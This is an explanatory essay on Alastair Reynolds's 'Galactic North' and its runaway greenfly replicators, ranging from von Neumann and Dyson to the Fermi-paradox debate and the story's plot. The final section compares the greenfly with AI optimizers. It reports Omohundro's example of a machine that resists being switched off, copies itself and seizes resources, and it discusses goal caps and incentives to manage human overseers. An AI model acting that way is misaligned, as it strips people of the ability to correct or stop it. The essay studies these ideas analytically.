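# Alastair Reynolds's "Galactic North" and the greenfly, machines that turn the galaxy into habitats

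## The story, the collection and the idea of self-replicating machines

"Galactic North" is a science fiction novelette by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds, published in the British magazine *Interzone* in July 1999. Its greenfly, named with the British word for aphids, are self-replicating machines, which build working copies of themselves from raw material. Their designers wanted them for terraforming, or making lifeless places fit for people to live in. They get loose, take planets apart and rebuild the rubble as orbiting habitats full of plants, and the societies that should have lived in those habitats die. Readers connect the greenfly with artificial intelligence because they resemble a well-known worry about it. When a machine acts to increase some measure (here, roughly, the amount of greenery in orbit), there may be no amount that counts as enough, and the measure may not include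 the survival of the machine's makers. The resemblance is easy to see but hard to define precisely, partly because Reynolds came to the story from astronomy and space opera and has never shown much interest in AI.

### Reynolds and the publication of the story

Reynolds was born in Barry in 1966 and received a doctorate in astrophysics from St Andrews in 1991. He worked at the European Space Agency's research centre in the Netherlands from that year until 2004, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair*. *Interzone* had already published his story "Nunivak Snowflakes" in June 1990. He was still a working scientist when "Galactic North" came out, shortly before his first novel, *Revelation Space* (2000).

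Reynolds told Locus, in *Alastair Reynolds* (2003), that he had only a passive interest in computers and the AI revolution, and that the subject "doesn't really engage me". He placed himself with Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, the writers he grew up on. This suggests that he didn't intend the greenfly as an allegory of AI, but it is weaker evidence against reading them that way, since he admitted in the same interview that he often has little idea what he is writing about until people start discussing it.

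The editor Gardner Dozois chose "Galactic North" for *The Year's Best Science Fiction: Seventeenth Annual Collection* (2000), and he and Jack Dann reprinted it in *Space Soldiers* (2001). In October 2006 Gollancz published it as the title story of *Galactic North*, a collection of eight stories, three of them new. The stories are arranged roughly by when they are set, so "Galactic North" comes last and ends the future history.

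| Story | First published | Approximate setting (AD) |
|---|---|---|
| "Great Wall of Mars" | 2000 | 2205 |
| "Glacial" | 2001 | 2217 |
| "A Spy in Europa" | 1997 | 2330–2340 |
| "Weather" | 2006 | 2358 |
| "Dilation Sleep" | 1990 | 2513–2540 |
| "Grafenwalder's Bestiary" | 2006 | 2550 |
| "Nightingale" | 2006 | 2600 |
| "Galactic North" | 1999 | 2303–40,000 |

The dates given for the setting are only moderately reliable. Reynolds says on his website that he keeps no "Bible" of background facts, makes things up as he goes and considers some inconsistency unavoidable.

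Gollancz has since split the collection between two volumes, both published on 17 July 2025. *The Revelation Space Collection Volume 1* contains six stories: "Dilation Sleep", "A Spy in Europa", "Galactic North", "Great Wall of Mars", "Glacial" and the novella *Diamond Dogs*. They appear in the order Reynolds published them, although the publisher calls this chronological order, so readers reach the end of the history halfway through the book. "Weather", "Grafenwalder's Bestiary" and "Nightingale" are in *The Revelation Space Collection Volume 2*.

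Duncan Lawie, who reviewed the 2006 collection for Strange Horizons, thought the title story had most of the faults and virtues of hard science fiction. He found its characters "barely adequate" to keep the plot on course, but its evocation of deep time magnificent. He noted that Revelation Space "has no room for an AI singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and read the greenfly plot as suggesting that a galactic culture, given enough time, can destroy itself by its own mistakes. His favourite story in the collection was "Weather". Ordinary readers have been warmer about the book as a whole, with about 80 per cent of some 9,700 Goodreads ratings giving it four or five stars.

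### What a newcomer needs to know about the setting

All eight stories share a future history called Revelation Space, named after the first novel. Its starships, called lighthuggers, travel just below the speed of light, so a trip between stars takes years or decades for people at home. Less time passes aboard ship because of time dilation, an effect of relativity. At 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, a crew ages one year while about 71 pass at home. A captain who keeps flying can outlive the civilisation she left. In "Galactic North", this allows a pursuit between two ships to last tens of thousands of years, so the same few people are present at both the theft that releases the greenfly and the end of human life in the galaxy.

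Reynolds's *Glossary for the Revelation Space universe* defines the other terms. Ultras are the permanent crews of lighthuggers. Conjoiners are a human faction who link their minds through brain implants, and their technology made starflight practical. Demarchists use implants less radically, to run a democracy in which everyone takes part in real time. Demarchists from the colony world of Fand developed the greenfly. The Melding Plague is a nanotechnological virus, probably alien, that corrupts implants and other tiny machines. It ended the Demarchist golden age in 2510. The novels also feature the Inhibitors, ancient alien machines that destroy species that take up starflight.

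The glossary also has an entry on "geld codes", software that prevents self-repairing machines from replicating. A machine without working geld codes is a "queen". People in Revelation Space have evidently thought about the danger of self-replicating machines and built in a safeguard. For almost twenty years before the story appeared, scientists had been arguing about whether such safeguards could work.

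### Von Neumann's automata and Dyson's replicators

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself without an infinite regress. A machine that works from a description of itself seems to need a description that includes the description, which must include another, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice, first as instructions and then as data to copy, so that it never has to contain itself. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the two in turn. The machine also carries a coded description of these three devices. The constructor follows this description to build a second set of devices, then the copier duplicates the description and the controller inserts the duplicate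 into the new machine.

Biology turned out to use the same method, with DNA as the description. This means that replicating machines can in principle mutate, which matters for the greenfly. If the copier makes an error, the altered description passes to the offspring and all their descendants.

Von Neumann died in 1957, and Arthur Burks edited and published the work in 1966. In 1970, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed uses for such machines in a lecture that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

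The most ambitious of these thought experiments is a terraforming scheme. A small rocket carries one automaton to Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. The automaton feeds on dirty ice, draws its power from the weak sunlight and builds small sailboats, each with a wide thin sail and a block of ice. A kind of catapult launches them, which takes little force because the moon's gravity is so low. The pressure of sunlight pushes them free of Saturn's gravity, and they then travel sunward to Mars, where the ice falls as a constant shower of meteors. The falling ice warms the air and then the ground, and within some years it rains. Dyson estimated that Enceladus holds enough ice to keep Mars warm for ten thousand years. He described no mechanism for stopping the process. The sailboats' only purpose is to deliver ice, and the size of the moon limits how much they can deliver.

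Dyson's desert machine extracts silicon and aluminium from ordinary rock and moisture from dry air. It runs on sunlight and delivers electricity along with the transmission lines to carry it. The descendants of one machine could produce a hundred times the power output of the United States. Dyson imagined limiting them through a law that lets the machines multiply on condition that each one stores a record of the original landscape and restores it if people abandon the site.

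Dyson also imagined a company selling an "industrial development kit" to poor countries. For a small down payment, a country would buy an egg machine that grows within a few years into a full set of basic industries with transport and communications. Growth stops when the design is complete, and the buyer can then alter the result freely. The guarantee holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the construction area while the system grows. A related kit would rebuild a run-down city to the architects' plan for a fixed fee. In 1979 Dyson added a fleet of seagoing machines, adapted from an older proposal by Edward Moore, that use solar power to distil fresh water and sail to a pumping station when their tanks are full.

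Dyson thought much more about what the machines would deliver than about how to limit their replication. A boat unloads when its tank is full, but that rule does not limit how many boats the fleet builds. The condition attached to the egg machine assumes that people have somewhere else to stay while it works. The Enceladus scheme is closest to the greenfly, since its machines consume one world to make another habitable. It is safe because nobody lives on Enceladus and the machines have no use for any other moon.

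### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Frank Tipler, then at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined sending the same machines beyond the solar system and used them to argue that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist. His paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980, and Tipler (1981) also published the argument in Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*. It begins with a probe that carries a replicator of roughly human intelligence. When the probe reaches a star, it mines asteroids and comets, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and sends them on to the next stars. It can also turn the debris into an O'Neill colony, a large artificial habitat in space. To populate the colony, it could synthesise a fertilised egg from stored genetic information and have robots raise the children.

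Each step outward takes the travel time plus the time the machine needs to copy itself. Tipler assumed that rockets of the day, helped by a swing past Jupiter and the Sun, could reach three ten-thousandths of the speed of light. At that speed, a hop of five light years takes about 17,000 years, copying adds comparatively little, and the machines fill a galaxy about 100,000 light years across in some 300 million years. At a twentieth of light speed, the same hop takes 100 years and copying another 100, so the total drops to 4 million years.

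The price stays low because only the first few probes cost anything. Tipler estimated three billion dollars for three of them, and the later ones go out "with no further expense to the original species", in the English wording reproduced in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so if anyone had launched such machines, they would have reached us long ago. We see none, so Tipler concluded that there is nobody else in the galaxy.

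Tipler considered that a species might not build self-replicating probes because it feared losing control of them. A copying error could drop the part of the program that keeps the machine obedient. Tipler offered three answers. Designers could weave the control program so tightly into the rest that a machine which lost it could no longer reproduce. The colonies that the probes set up could hunt down any machines that escaped control. Or the makers could decide not to mind, since a machine with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal and a legitimate heir.

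The weaving is the serious proposal, but even a very low failure rate could be too high. If one copy in a billion came out uncontrolled but fertile, a programme that made a copy for each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars would produce about a hundred strays, which would then breed. The colonies might cope with a few of them, provided the colonists were still alive and no weaker than the machines they were hunting. The argument that the machines would be heirs depends on their having minds, and it offers little comfort if what escapes is closer to an insect.

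Tipler published a shorter version in *Physics Today* in April 1981, and it soon drew objections. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von Neumann machines* (1982) reported complaints that such machines would be ravenous and that their programs could change. A letter printed alongside Leonard Ornstein's reply objected to the whole method because nobody has the data for a theory of how alien societies behave.

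The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman made the danger of self-replicating machines central to their 1983 paper "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", which Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* discusses together with Tipler's paper. They accepted for the sake of argument that the machines were possible, but argued that they would not stop at one copy per star. A prudent civilisation would therefore not build them, and would destroy any it found. The empty sky would then be evidence of other species' caution, not of how many there are.

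A rough calculation shows why doubling is so alarming. If a thousand-tonne machine copies itself once a century, and its copies do the same, its descendants will outweigh the Earth after 63 doublings, or 6,300 years. Matching the mass of all the stars in the galaxy would take about 116 doublings, or less than 12,000 years. Light needs far longer than that to cross the galaxy, so travel time would limit the machines' spread much more than copying time.

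Tipler's argument requires only one civilisation ever to have launched probes, while Sagan and Newman's requires every civilisation to have held back or cleaned up after those that did not. Tipler's premise therefore looks safer, but he also needs the probes to keep working for hundreds of millions of years without going wrong, and if they did go wrong the result would be very visible. The absence of machines in our solar system is equally consistent with an empty galaxy and one whose civilisations are careful. In "Galactic North", human beings are the civilisation that fails to take such care.

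Reynolds knew at least part of this literature. In the Locus interview, he praised *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* as full of ideas to mine for stories, though he did not connect it to the greenfly. The 1986 book, by John Barrow and Tipler, restates the probe argument. Replicators also appear early in his *Revelation Space universe timeline*, where "Von Neumann robots" carry fertilised human cells to other stars between 2090 and 2110, much as Tipler proposed. Most of the societies the robots establish fail within two or three generations.

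## How the greenfly are released, spread and resist containment

### The plot from 2303 to AD 40,000

"Galactic North" opens in 2303 with the greenfly as cargo on the lighthugger *Hirondelle*, which is also carrying twenty thousand frozen colonists. Pirates attack while the ship is stopped for repairs in an uninhabited system. The captain, Irravel Veda, considers activating the greenfly, which she thinks could easily swarm over the pirate ship and take it apart, and perhaps help repair her own, but she decides against it. The pirates capture the ship, interrogate her under torture, and leave with the greenfly and nearly all the colonists. She wakes with no memory of the interrogation.

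The rest of the story is a chase. Irravel repairs the *Hirondelle* with help from Remontoire, a Conjoiner passenger, and Mirsky, an interrogator the pirates left behind. They catch up with the pirates in 2328, and Mirsky kills the captain, Run Seven. But Irravel's former second-in-command, Markarian, flees in the pirates' ship with the remaining colonists. She follows him for thousands of years, surviving her own death through a copied mind and a cloned body. Each time she stops, centuries have passed and the news about the greenfly is worse.

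In 2931 she tries to buy weapons from the Nestbuilders, aliens who have kept their starships despite the Inhibitors, and learns what happened to her cargo. According to the Revelation Space Wiki, somebody had taken the machines to the star Ross 128, where they malfunctioned, destroyed the planets and turned them into trillions of domes full of vegetation. The inhabitants could not stop them and apparently died. By 3354, when Mirsky dies an old woman, the greenfly have begun spreading to other systems and every attempt to contain them has failed.

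In 4161 Irravel stops at the Pleiades, a star cluster about 440 light years from the Sun. The greenfly are now consuming whole systems and surging outward in branching waves. The local Islanders know the hijacking only as a myth, which they perform as a ritual play. Irravel plays herself in it. Afterwards she tells them who she is, but they don't believe her because so many others named Irravel have made the same claim.

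Irravel finally reaches Markarian in 9730, far above the disc of the galaxy, in the direction that gives the story its title. By then, most of human civilisation has gone. The two captains compare what they know about 2303 and learn that both gave in. Markarian handed over the codes to the colonists' caskets because Seven made him watch Irravel being tortured. Under that torture, she gave up the greenfly and the codes that activate them.

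A radio message then arrives from Remontoire, asking for help. He has survived with a few other Conjoiners in orbit around a pulsar. Because signals take so long to cross these distances, Irravel doesn't meet him until about AD 40,000, on Hope, a hollow asteroid that the Conjoiners have launched out of the galaxy. They recover the colonists, whom Markarian has stored as data, and leave to start again elsewhere, with a vast swarm of greenfly close behind.

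### Where and when the outbreak begins

Reynolds's timeline confirms the dates 2931, 3354, 4161 and 40,000. It has no entry for 2303 or 9730, so those two rest on summaries of the story. The timeline puts the "Emergence of the Green Wave" in 2950, nineteen years after the Nestbuilders tell Irravel about the first outbreak. Both dates can be right if Ross 128 fell earlier and 2950 is when the machines were dismantling many systems at once.

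Reynolds's own timeline dates the outbreak to 2950. Some accounts of the series put it after a four-hundred-year golden age that followed the defeat of the Inhibitors. Reynolds ends that war in 2850, so the greenfly would not appear until about 3250. His date is the better guide because he kept it years after publishing both "Galactic North" and *Absolution Gap* (2003), the novel in which the greenfly return. The copy of the timeline on the Revelation Space Wiki, which still gives 2950, carries a 2010 copyright notice.

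He doesn't name the star. Plot summaries identify it as Ross 128, and some add that it is also the sun of Diadem, the ice planet in "Glacial". Others place Diadem at Ross 248, which is in another part of the sky. Ross 128 is the better-supported site for the outbreak, and the link with Diadem is probably a mistake. Both stars are real red dwarfs within about eleven light years of the Sun, so the choice hardly affects any estimate of how far the machines could spread.

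The number of habitats is also uncertain, with "trillions" in most accounts and "millions" in at least one. If the greenfly broke up a planet as heavy as the Earth to make a trillion habitats, each would get six billion tonnes, about the weight of a ball of rock 1.6 kilometres across. If they made only a million, each would get enough for a ball more than 150 kilometres across, which is closer to a small moon than a dome. Trillions looks more likely, though we can't confirm this from the timeline.

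### How the machines work

The greenfly consume planets, moons and loose rubble. Unlike Dyson's automaton on Enceladus, they can use anything orbiting a star, including starships if Irravel was right in 2303.

The machines break this matter up and use it to build domes and more greenfly. The more of it they put into copies, the faster they multiply, but the fewer habitats they build. If they built only habitats, they would never leave their first system. By 4161 the waves moving between the stars contain a substantial fraction of the mass that used to orbit them, so a large part of each system evidently leaves as machinery, while the rest becomes gardens.

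The finished domes orbit the star, and greenfly tend the plants inside. From a distance the star looks green, which is odd because a hot body gives off light across a wide range of colours, and one whose output peaks in the green looks white. Reynolds uses this as a clue. In a passage that Reboil's *Galactic North* reproduces, he explains that something is removing light from the stars at the frequencies chlorophyll absorbs: "Stars were shining through curtains of vegetation, like lanterns in a forest."

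One planet might plausibly provide enough material for such a curtain, at least around a small star. An Earth's mass, spread evenly over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, comes to about 21 kilograms per square metre, roughly the weight of double glazing, which leaves very little for soil and water. Around a dim red dwarf, the plants would have to orbit much closer in, so the same mass would cover a far smaller area and supply several tonnes per square metre.

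The only limit on the greenfly in the story is their plants' need for light. They leave pulsars alone, which is how Remontoire's group survives. A pulsar, the collapsed, spinning remnant of an exploded star, gives off too little visible light to keep vegetation alive and usually has little matter in orbit. No account of the story explains why a swarm then follows Hope out of the galaxy, where there is even less light. Perhaps the machines follow to collect the asteroid as raw material and carry it back to a star.

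### What went wrong with them

No source explains the malfunction. The greenfly still turn lifeless matter into habitats, as the Demarchists of Fand designed them to, but they also convert inhabited planets and don't stop.

Reynolds doesn't connect the greenfly to the geld codes in his glossary, though readers of the glossary will suspect a link. Geld codes are for machines that should never breed, but greenfly have to breed, because a single machine could never dismantle a planet. In the glossary's terms every working greenfly is a "queen", so its designers needed some other safeguard. The only one that figures in the plot is the activation codes, which control when the machines start, and nobody in the story seems to have a code to stop them.

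Another possible cause is a copying error of the kind von Neumann's scheme allows. If the error had happened late, many lineages would have escaped it, and obedient greenfly would be working alongside rogue ones. The machines in the story all seem to behave alike, which suggests an early cause: an error in the first few generations, a flaw in the original design, or tampering by the pirates. This is weak evidence, though, because a lineage that breeds without limit will soon outnumber one that doesn't, no matter when it first appears.

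### How fast they could spread

If one greenfly weighed a tonne and the population doubled every month, its descendants would weigh about 4.7 × 10²¹ tonnes after six years (72 doublings), nearly as much as the Earth (about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes). At one doubling a year, the same growth would take 72 years.

Almost all the damage happens in the last few doublings. Ten months before the end, the machines have used less than a thousandth of the planet, and twenty months before the end, less than a millionth. People who wait until the loss is obvious have very little time left. A wave from a neighbouring star starts with many machines, and if it brings a thousandth of the Earth's mass, it needs only ten doublings to use up the planet.

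This calculation assumes that every machine keeps copying, that none breaks down, that any kind of rock will do and that power is unlimited. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Over six years, the machines would need on average a third of one per cent of the Sun's entire output, millions of times more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Ross 128 emits roughly 0.4 per cent as much power as the Sun, so dismantling a planet like ours there would take the star's entire output for nearly six years. Unless the greenfly have another source of energy, they could not dismantle the planet much faster than they would by doubling once a month.

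The greenfly cannot spread between stars faster than light. The table shows how far they would travel at three average speeds, and what share of the galaxy they would cover. It treats the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light years wide, with the Sun 26,000 light years from the centre, and assumes that the greenfly spread outward in a circle from the Sun's neighbourhood, starting in 2303 and never pausing.

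| Average speed of the front | By 9730 | By 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 7,400 light years, 2% | 37,700 light years, 46% |
| Half the speed of light | 3,700 light years, 0.6% | 18,800 light years, 14% |
| One sixth of the speed of light | 1,200 light years, 0.06% | 6,300 light years, 1.6% |

The top row is an upper limit, because no machine reaches light speed, each stop for copying takes time, and the count starts in 2303, the year of the theft, centuries before the Green Wave. If the spread starts in 2950 instead, the figure for 9730 falls to 1.8 per cent.

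The bottom row is based on a hint in the prologue to *Absolution Gap*, which BingeBooks includes as a sample. A woman on an ocean planet that is being evacuated looks at the nearest star, "a handful of light-years away", which has turned green. She was there when people evacuated that system thirty years earlier. If a handful means five, and the machines reached that star soon after the people left, the front has not crossed five light years in thirty years, so it is moving at less than a sixth of the speed of light. This estimate covers only one hop, and the machines may get faster later.

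Even if the greenfly spread at the speed of light, more than half of the galaxy is untouched when the survivors leave it in AD 40,000. Most human civilisation is still lost by 9730 because it also occupies only a small region around the Sun. People can't travel faster than light either, and their first near-light-speed ship leaves Mars only in 2205. A crew that keeps flying can stay ahead of the greenfly indefinitely, but people who stop to build something are in danger.

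### The Inhibitors and the Shadows

*Absolution Gap* provides a reason why the greenfly were not a problem sooner: the Inhibitors had been holding them down.

The Inhibitors are what remains of a species that survived the Dawn War, a fight over the galaxy's resources about a billion years before the novels. They began as warm-blooded land animals, merged with machines and eventually became entirely machine. The fan analysis *Absolution Gap (spoilers!)* explains their mission, with chapter references. In three billion years the Andromeda galaxy will collide with ours, and the Inhibitors mean to limit the harm, partly by moving stars. They believe that many species pursuing their own plans would wreck this project, so they exterminate any species that develops interstellar travel. They don't oppose life itself, and they intend to end the suppression once the collision is over. Astronomers expect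 few stars or planets to hit each other in such a collision, because galaxies are mostly empty space. The Inhibitors have become slower to notice civilisations, and Clavain, a central figure in the novels, suspects that this is why they have become so brutal.

SF Encyclopedia treats the Inhibitors as a response to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. They also do the cleaning up that Sagan and Newman's argument requires. The greenfly travel between stars and take over whole systems, so the Inhibitors presumably treat them as they would a starfaring species.

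In the epilogue to the novel, humans have beaten the Inhibitors with weapons from the Nestbuilders, and the greenfly are spreading unchecked. Reynolds's dates support this account, since the Green Wave begins a century after the war ends. But the Inhibitors become aware of humanity only through the events of *Revelation Space*, which reach their climax in 2567, more than 250 years after the pirates steal the greenfly. Something else must explain why the greenfly did not spread before then, and the simplest guess is that nobody had switched them on.

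The later novel *Inhibitor Phase* (2021) tells part of the story in between, as its characters look for a way to fight the Inhibitors in the decades up to 2858. It adds nothing about the greenfly, which "are not yet a thing" at that point, according to the blog Patterns in Randomness (2025). SciFi Mind's review, *Inhibitor Phase by Alastair Reynolds*, describes an ending that sets up the next step in the war.

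It is strange that people who can defeat the Inhibitors can't defeat machines that the Inhibitors kept under control. The fan analysis raises this puzzle and suggests that the greenfly may have had too long a head start. The doubling arithmetic supports that answer, because a force already present around many stars can destroy an outbreak while it still weighs a few thousand tonnes, while a fleet that arrives a few years later may face the mass of a planet. Some summaries of the series add that the greenfly had absorbed parts of the Melding Plague and of Inhibitor technology, which would make them much harder to kill, but Reynolds doesn't mention this in his glossary or timeline. The analysis also proposes making a deal with the Inhibitors and letting them handle the greenfly, which nobody in the books appears to try.

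*Absolution Gap* contains a second set of runaway terraformers. The Shadows, who communicate by gravity waves, say they live in another universe or a very distant part of this one. They once spread through nearly all of it. Since their earliest days in space they have been fleeing machines of their own making that behave just like greenfly, and the weapons they tried only made things worse. They offer to destroy the Inhibitors in return for a modest amount of room on our side. The human characters turn them down. The Nestbuilders have apparently exterminated one species for dealing with the Shadows.

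Everything known about the Shadows comes from the Shadows themselves, who have their own aims. The fan analysis considers three explanations for the match with the greenfly. It could be coincidence, which would be poor storytelling. The Shadows could be lying, but then they would already need to know about the greenfly. Or they could be fleeing the real greenfly, which would make them our descendants from millions of years in the future, trying to escape into the past. The analysis favours the third explanation, which has some support in the novel, where the Shadows say they were once a lot like us. But its writer had not yet read "Galactic North", and Reynolds leaves the question open. If this explanation is right, the people who leave the galaxy in AD 40,000 escape only for a time, because the greenfly eventually follow them everywhere.

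## Are the greenfly an optimizer with an unbounded goal?

The main reason to compare the greenfly with an AI that has an unbounded goal is that they never stop. Mould also keeps spreading while it has food, but it isn't an optimizer, because an optimizer selects its actions by how much they raise some measure. The comparison therefore holds only if the greenfly both lack a limit and choose their actions this way. The story gives much better evidence that they lack a limit than that they choose their actions.

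### The parable as an argument

Read as a parable, the story makes roughly this argument:

1. The Demarchists of Fand want homes for people.
2. They build machines whose working instruction is to turn matter into habitats.
3. While there is spare rock and somebody needs a home, following the instruction also fulfils the wish.
4. Once the spare rock is gone or everybody has a home, the machines carry on as before, and an inhabited planet is matter too.

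The wish had a limit that the instruction left out. The *Hirondelle* was carrying twenty thousand colonists, so even at one dome each they needed only twenty thousand domes. If the first outbreak made a trillion, it made fifty million per colonist. A human builder would have stopped once the clients had somewhere to live, even if the contract didn't say to.

The instruction also gives no weight to people who already live on a planet, so the machines could destroy an inhabited planet without any hostility. If it would yield the same number of domes as a dead one, a machine that counts only domes has no reason to spare it and will start with whichever planet is nearer.

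People could have survived both mistakes if they had been able to switch the greenfly off once they noticed, but the codes seem only to start the machines.

### Paperclips and gardens

Four years after Reynolds's story, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known machine of this kind in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It is a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. The product is silly as part of the argument, to show that intelligence alone does not make a goal sensible.

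The greenfly make good habitats, as their designers wanted, and the plants in any one dome are healthy. The harm comes only from the number of domes and the loss of what they replaced. The greenfly illustrate how a real project might go wrong better than the paperclip maximizer does, because nobody would order a galaxy of paperclips, but people did order the gardens and would have been glad of the first few thousand.

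In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why the product might hardly matter. More matter and energy will usually help a capable machine achieve its goal, whatever that is, and so will staying switched on. His example was a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take special care, resists being turned off, copies itself onto other machines and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety. Later writers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The final goal need not mention resources, as the LessWrong post *Paperclips can't fight back* points out.

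The greenfly gather resources without limit, as Omohundro's argument predicts, but not for the reason he gives. His chess robot has to work out that more hardware would help it win. The greenfly don't need to make such an inference, because they build habitats out of matter and their designers gave them the ability to copy themselves. They show what unlimited resource gathering would look like, but they are poor evidence that a machine would arrive at it by reasoning.

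The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* (2020) adds the condition that the final goal must be unbounded. One of its examples fits this condition poorly. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. That goal is bounded, because it is met once the machine finds a proof. If it can still lead to a takeover, a finite target might not have been enough to stop the greenfly.

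### Capped and uncapped goals

Suppose a machine's score is the number of habitats. Each new habitat adds 1, whether it is the second or the trillion-and-first, so there is always a reason to build another. If the machine could go on to build another trillion, switching it off would make its final score a trillion lower.

If the measure is capped at K habitats, success counts as 1 when there are at least K and 0 when there are fewer. A machine that is certain it has reached K gains nothing from building more. The economist Herbert Simon called aiming for enough "satisficing", and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) illustrates it with a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night, not the most it could find.

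The problem arises when the machine is uncertain of its count. It then does best by its own measure when it raises the probability that there are at least K habitats. If another round of building raises that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the machine's expected score rises by 0.0009. If building has no downside for the machine, even this tiny gain is reason enough to build. The next round adds only a tenth as much, but the machine builds again for the same reason.

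| Confidence before the round | Confidence after it | Gain | If building is free | If each round costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 | Builds | Builds |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 | Builds | Builds |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 | Builds | Stops |

The machine could also recount the habitats it has, which would be less destructive, but if neither recounting nor building is penalized, it has reason to do both. Greenfly would be unsure how many intact habitats they had, because news from a star ten light years away is ten years old and domes presumably break.

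Replication makes a cap harder to apply. If each machine has its own cap of ten habitats, the cap on the whole population rises with every copy. After forty doublings there are about a trillion machines, which can build ten trillion habitats without any machine exceeding its cap. An effective cap would have to limit the total built by all the machines, but they are too far apart to keep an up-to-date count.

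The cap may also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports that when the satisfaction level is too high, its model keeps exploring and never settles down. If each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars could support a trillion domes, the galaxy could hold at most 10²³ domes. Greenfly with a cap above that would behave exactly like greenfly with no cap, so the story can't establish that their goal is strictly unbounded.

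Even an imperfect cap would make the machine more likely to obey the stop command. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the chance of a human override acts as a penalty on any goal that takes time to carry out, which gives the machine an incentive to manage the people who could stop it. But it concedes that an agent that stops optimizing at a threshold "may never price the veto at all". In the example above, the machine that counts every habitat stands to lose a trillion by being switched off, while one that is already 99.9 per cent sure of success loses at most 0.001, so a small penalty for resisting would be enough to make it comply.

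### Putting a price on building

The last column of the table shows why designers might penalize a machine for effort. With a penalty of 0.0001 per round, the machine stops at 99.99 per cent confidence. The penalty has to be about the right size, because a much smaller one allows many more rounds and one larger than the value of the whole project stops the machine from building anything.

It is also hard to say whose effort counts when a machine replicates itself. If only a greenfly's own work counts against it, it can build one copy and leave the rest of the job to its descendants. The designers would have to count everything those descendants do as well, including work at other stars centuries later.

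The designers could instead penalize side effects, subtracting from the machines' score for every change to the world except the habitats. But terraforming consists of changing the world. A penalty per tonne of rock would be the same for a dead moon as for an inhabited one, so a penalty high enough to protect the inhabited moon would also stop work on the dead one. To spare only the inhabited moon, the designers would have to tell the machines what is worth sparing, which was missing from the original instruction.

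Another approach is to optimize less hard. *The Veto Variable* mentions the "quantilizer" as a way of exploiting bounded optimization. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of a set of ordinary actions instead of always taking the best one. If ordinary terraforming crews almost never dismantle inhabited planets, a machine that imitates them in this way will rarely do so either. But with trillions of machines making choices, it could still happen often.

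### Could they be mindless replicators?

All of this assumes that the greenfly weigh one action against another, which they may not do. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines could outcompete bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this the "gray goo" problem. Such machines wouldn't need a goal. If a copying error made one of them copy itself more, its descendants would come to outnumber the rest.

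The greenfly, which Reynolds named after a fast-breeding insect, fit this description quite well. In the published summaries they never plan ahead, bargain, hide or deceive anyone. They avoid pulsars, but anything that needs light to live would do the same. Even the swarm that follows Hope out of the galaxy may only be heading for the nearest lump of matter. Their resistance to every attempt at containment might suggest that they adapt to their enemies, but the speed of their doubling can also explain it.

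The gardens are harder to explain. Gardening slows copying, so errors that favour copying should also favour greenfly that neglect the gardens. Suppose gardening greenfly double every two months and a mutant that never gardens doubles every month. Even if there is only one mutant for every million gardeners at first, the mutants will match the gardeners in number after about 40 months. Yet stars are still turning green centuries after the first outbreak, which suggests that greenfly are still gardening.

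Readers of the LessWrong story *The last paperclip* had a similar disagreement about its paperclip-making probes. One thought it obvious that natural selection would take over, and that probes which put survival ahead of paperclips would kill off the others. Another replied that selection changes little if the machines copy themselves too slowly or vary too little, and that they die out if they make too many errors.

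Greenfly that still garden after centuries probably copy themselves very accurately. This weakens the theory that a series of errors turned them into pure replicators. But a single early error, or a flaw in the design, could have removed a limit and left the gardening intact. Their gardening doesn't show that they are optimizers either, because a fixed routine of making some copies and some gardens would produce the same green stars.

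An optimizer trying to maximize habitats would probably turn most of the available rock into machines before building any habitats, while machines following a fixed routine would build them all along. Suppose a machine can spend each month either copying itself or building one habitat. If it only builds, it has 12 habitats after a year. If it and its descendants copy themselves for eleven months and all build in the twelfth, they have 2,048. The summaries don't describe the order of events around any one star, so they don't show which pattern the greenfly follow. A fixed routine that nobody limited is the simplest explanation, since it requires the least intelligence.

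### The pirates, and what Reynolds says

The other alternative to the AI reading is that people are at fault. Pirates got the greenfly and their activation codes by torturing Irravel. "People" is slightly loose here, since the pirate captain, Run Seven, is a genetically engineered pig. In Strange Horizons, Duncan Lawie took the story to be about a culture's own mistakes. On this view, the lesson is about theft and how insecure any secret is when someone can be tortured into revealing it.

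The theft explains how the machines got loose, but not why they destroyed planets. Pirates would gain nothing from destroying planets they could rob, and the summaries describe what happened at Ross 128 as a malfunction. In the story, Reynolds doesn't say whether the flaw was in the design or the thieves caused it by damaging the machines or removing a safeguard. A design flaw would have led to the same destruction even if the machines had been delivered as intended, so better security would only have delayed it. If the thieves caused the flaw, people are to blame for both the release and the destruction.

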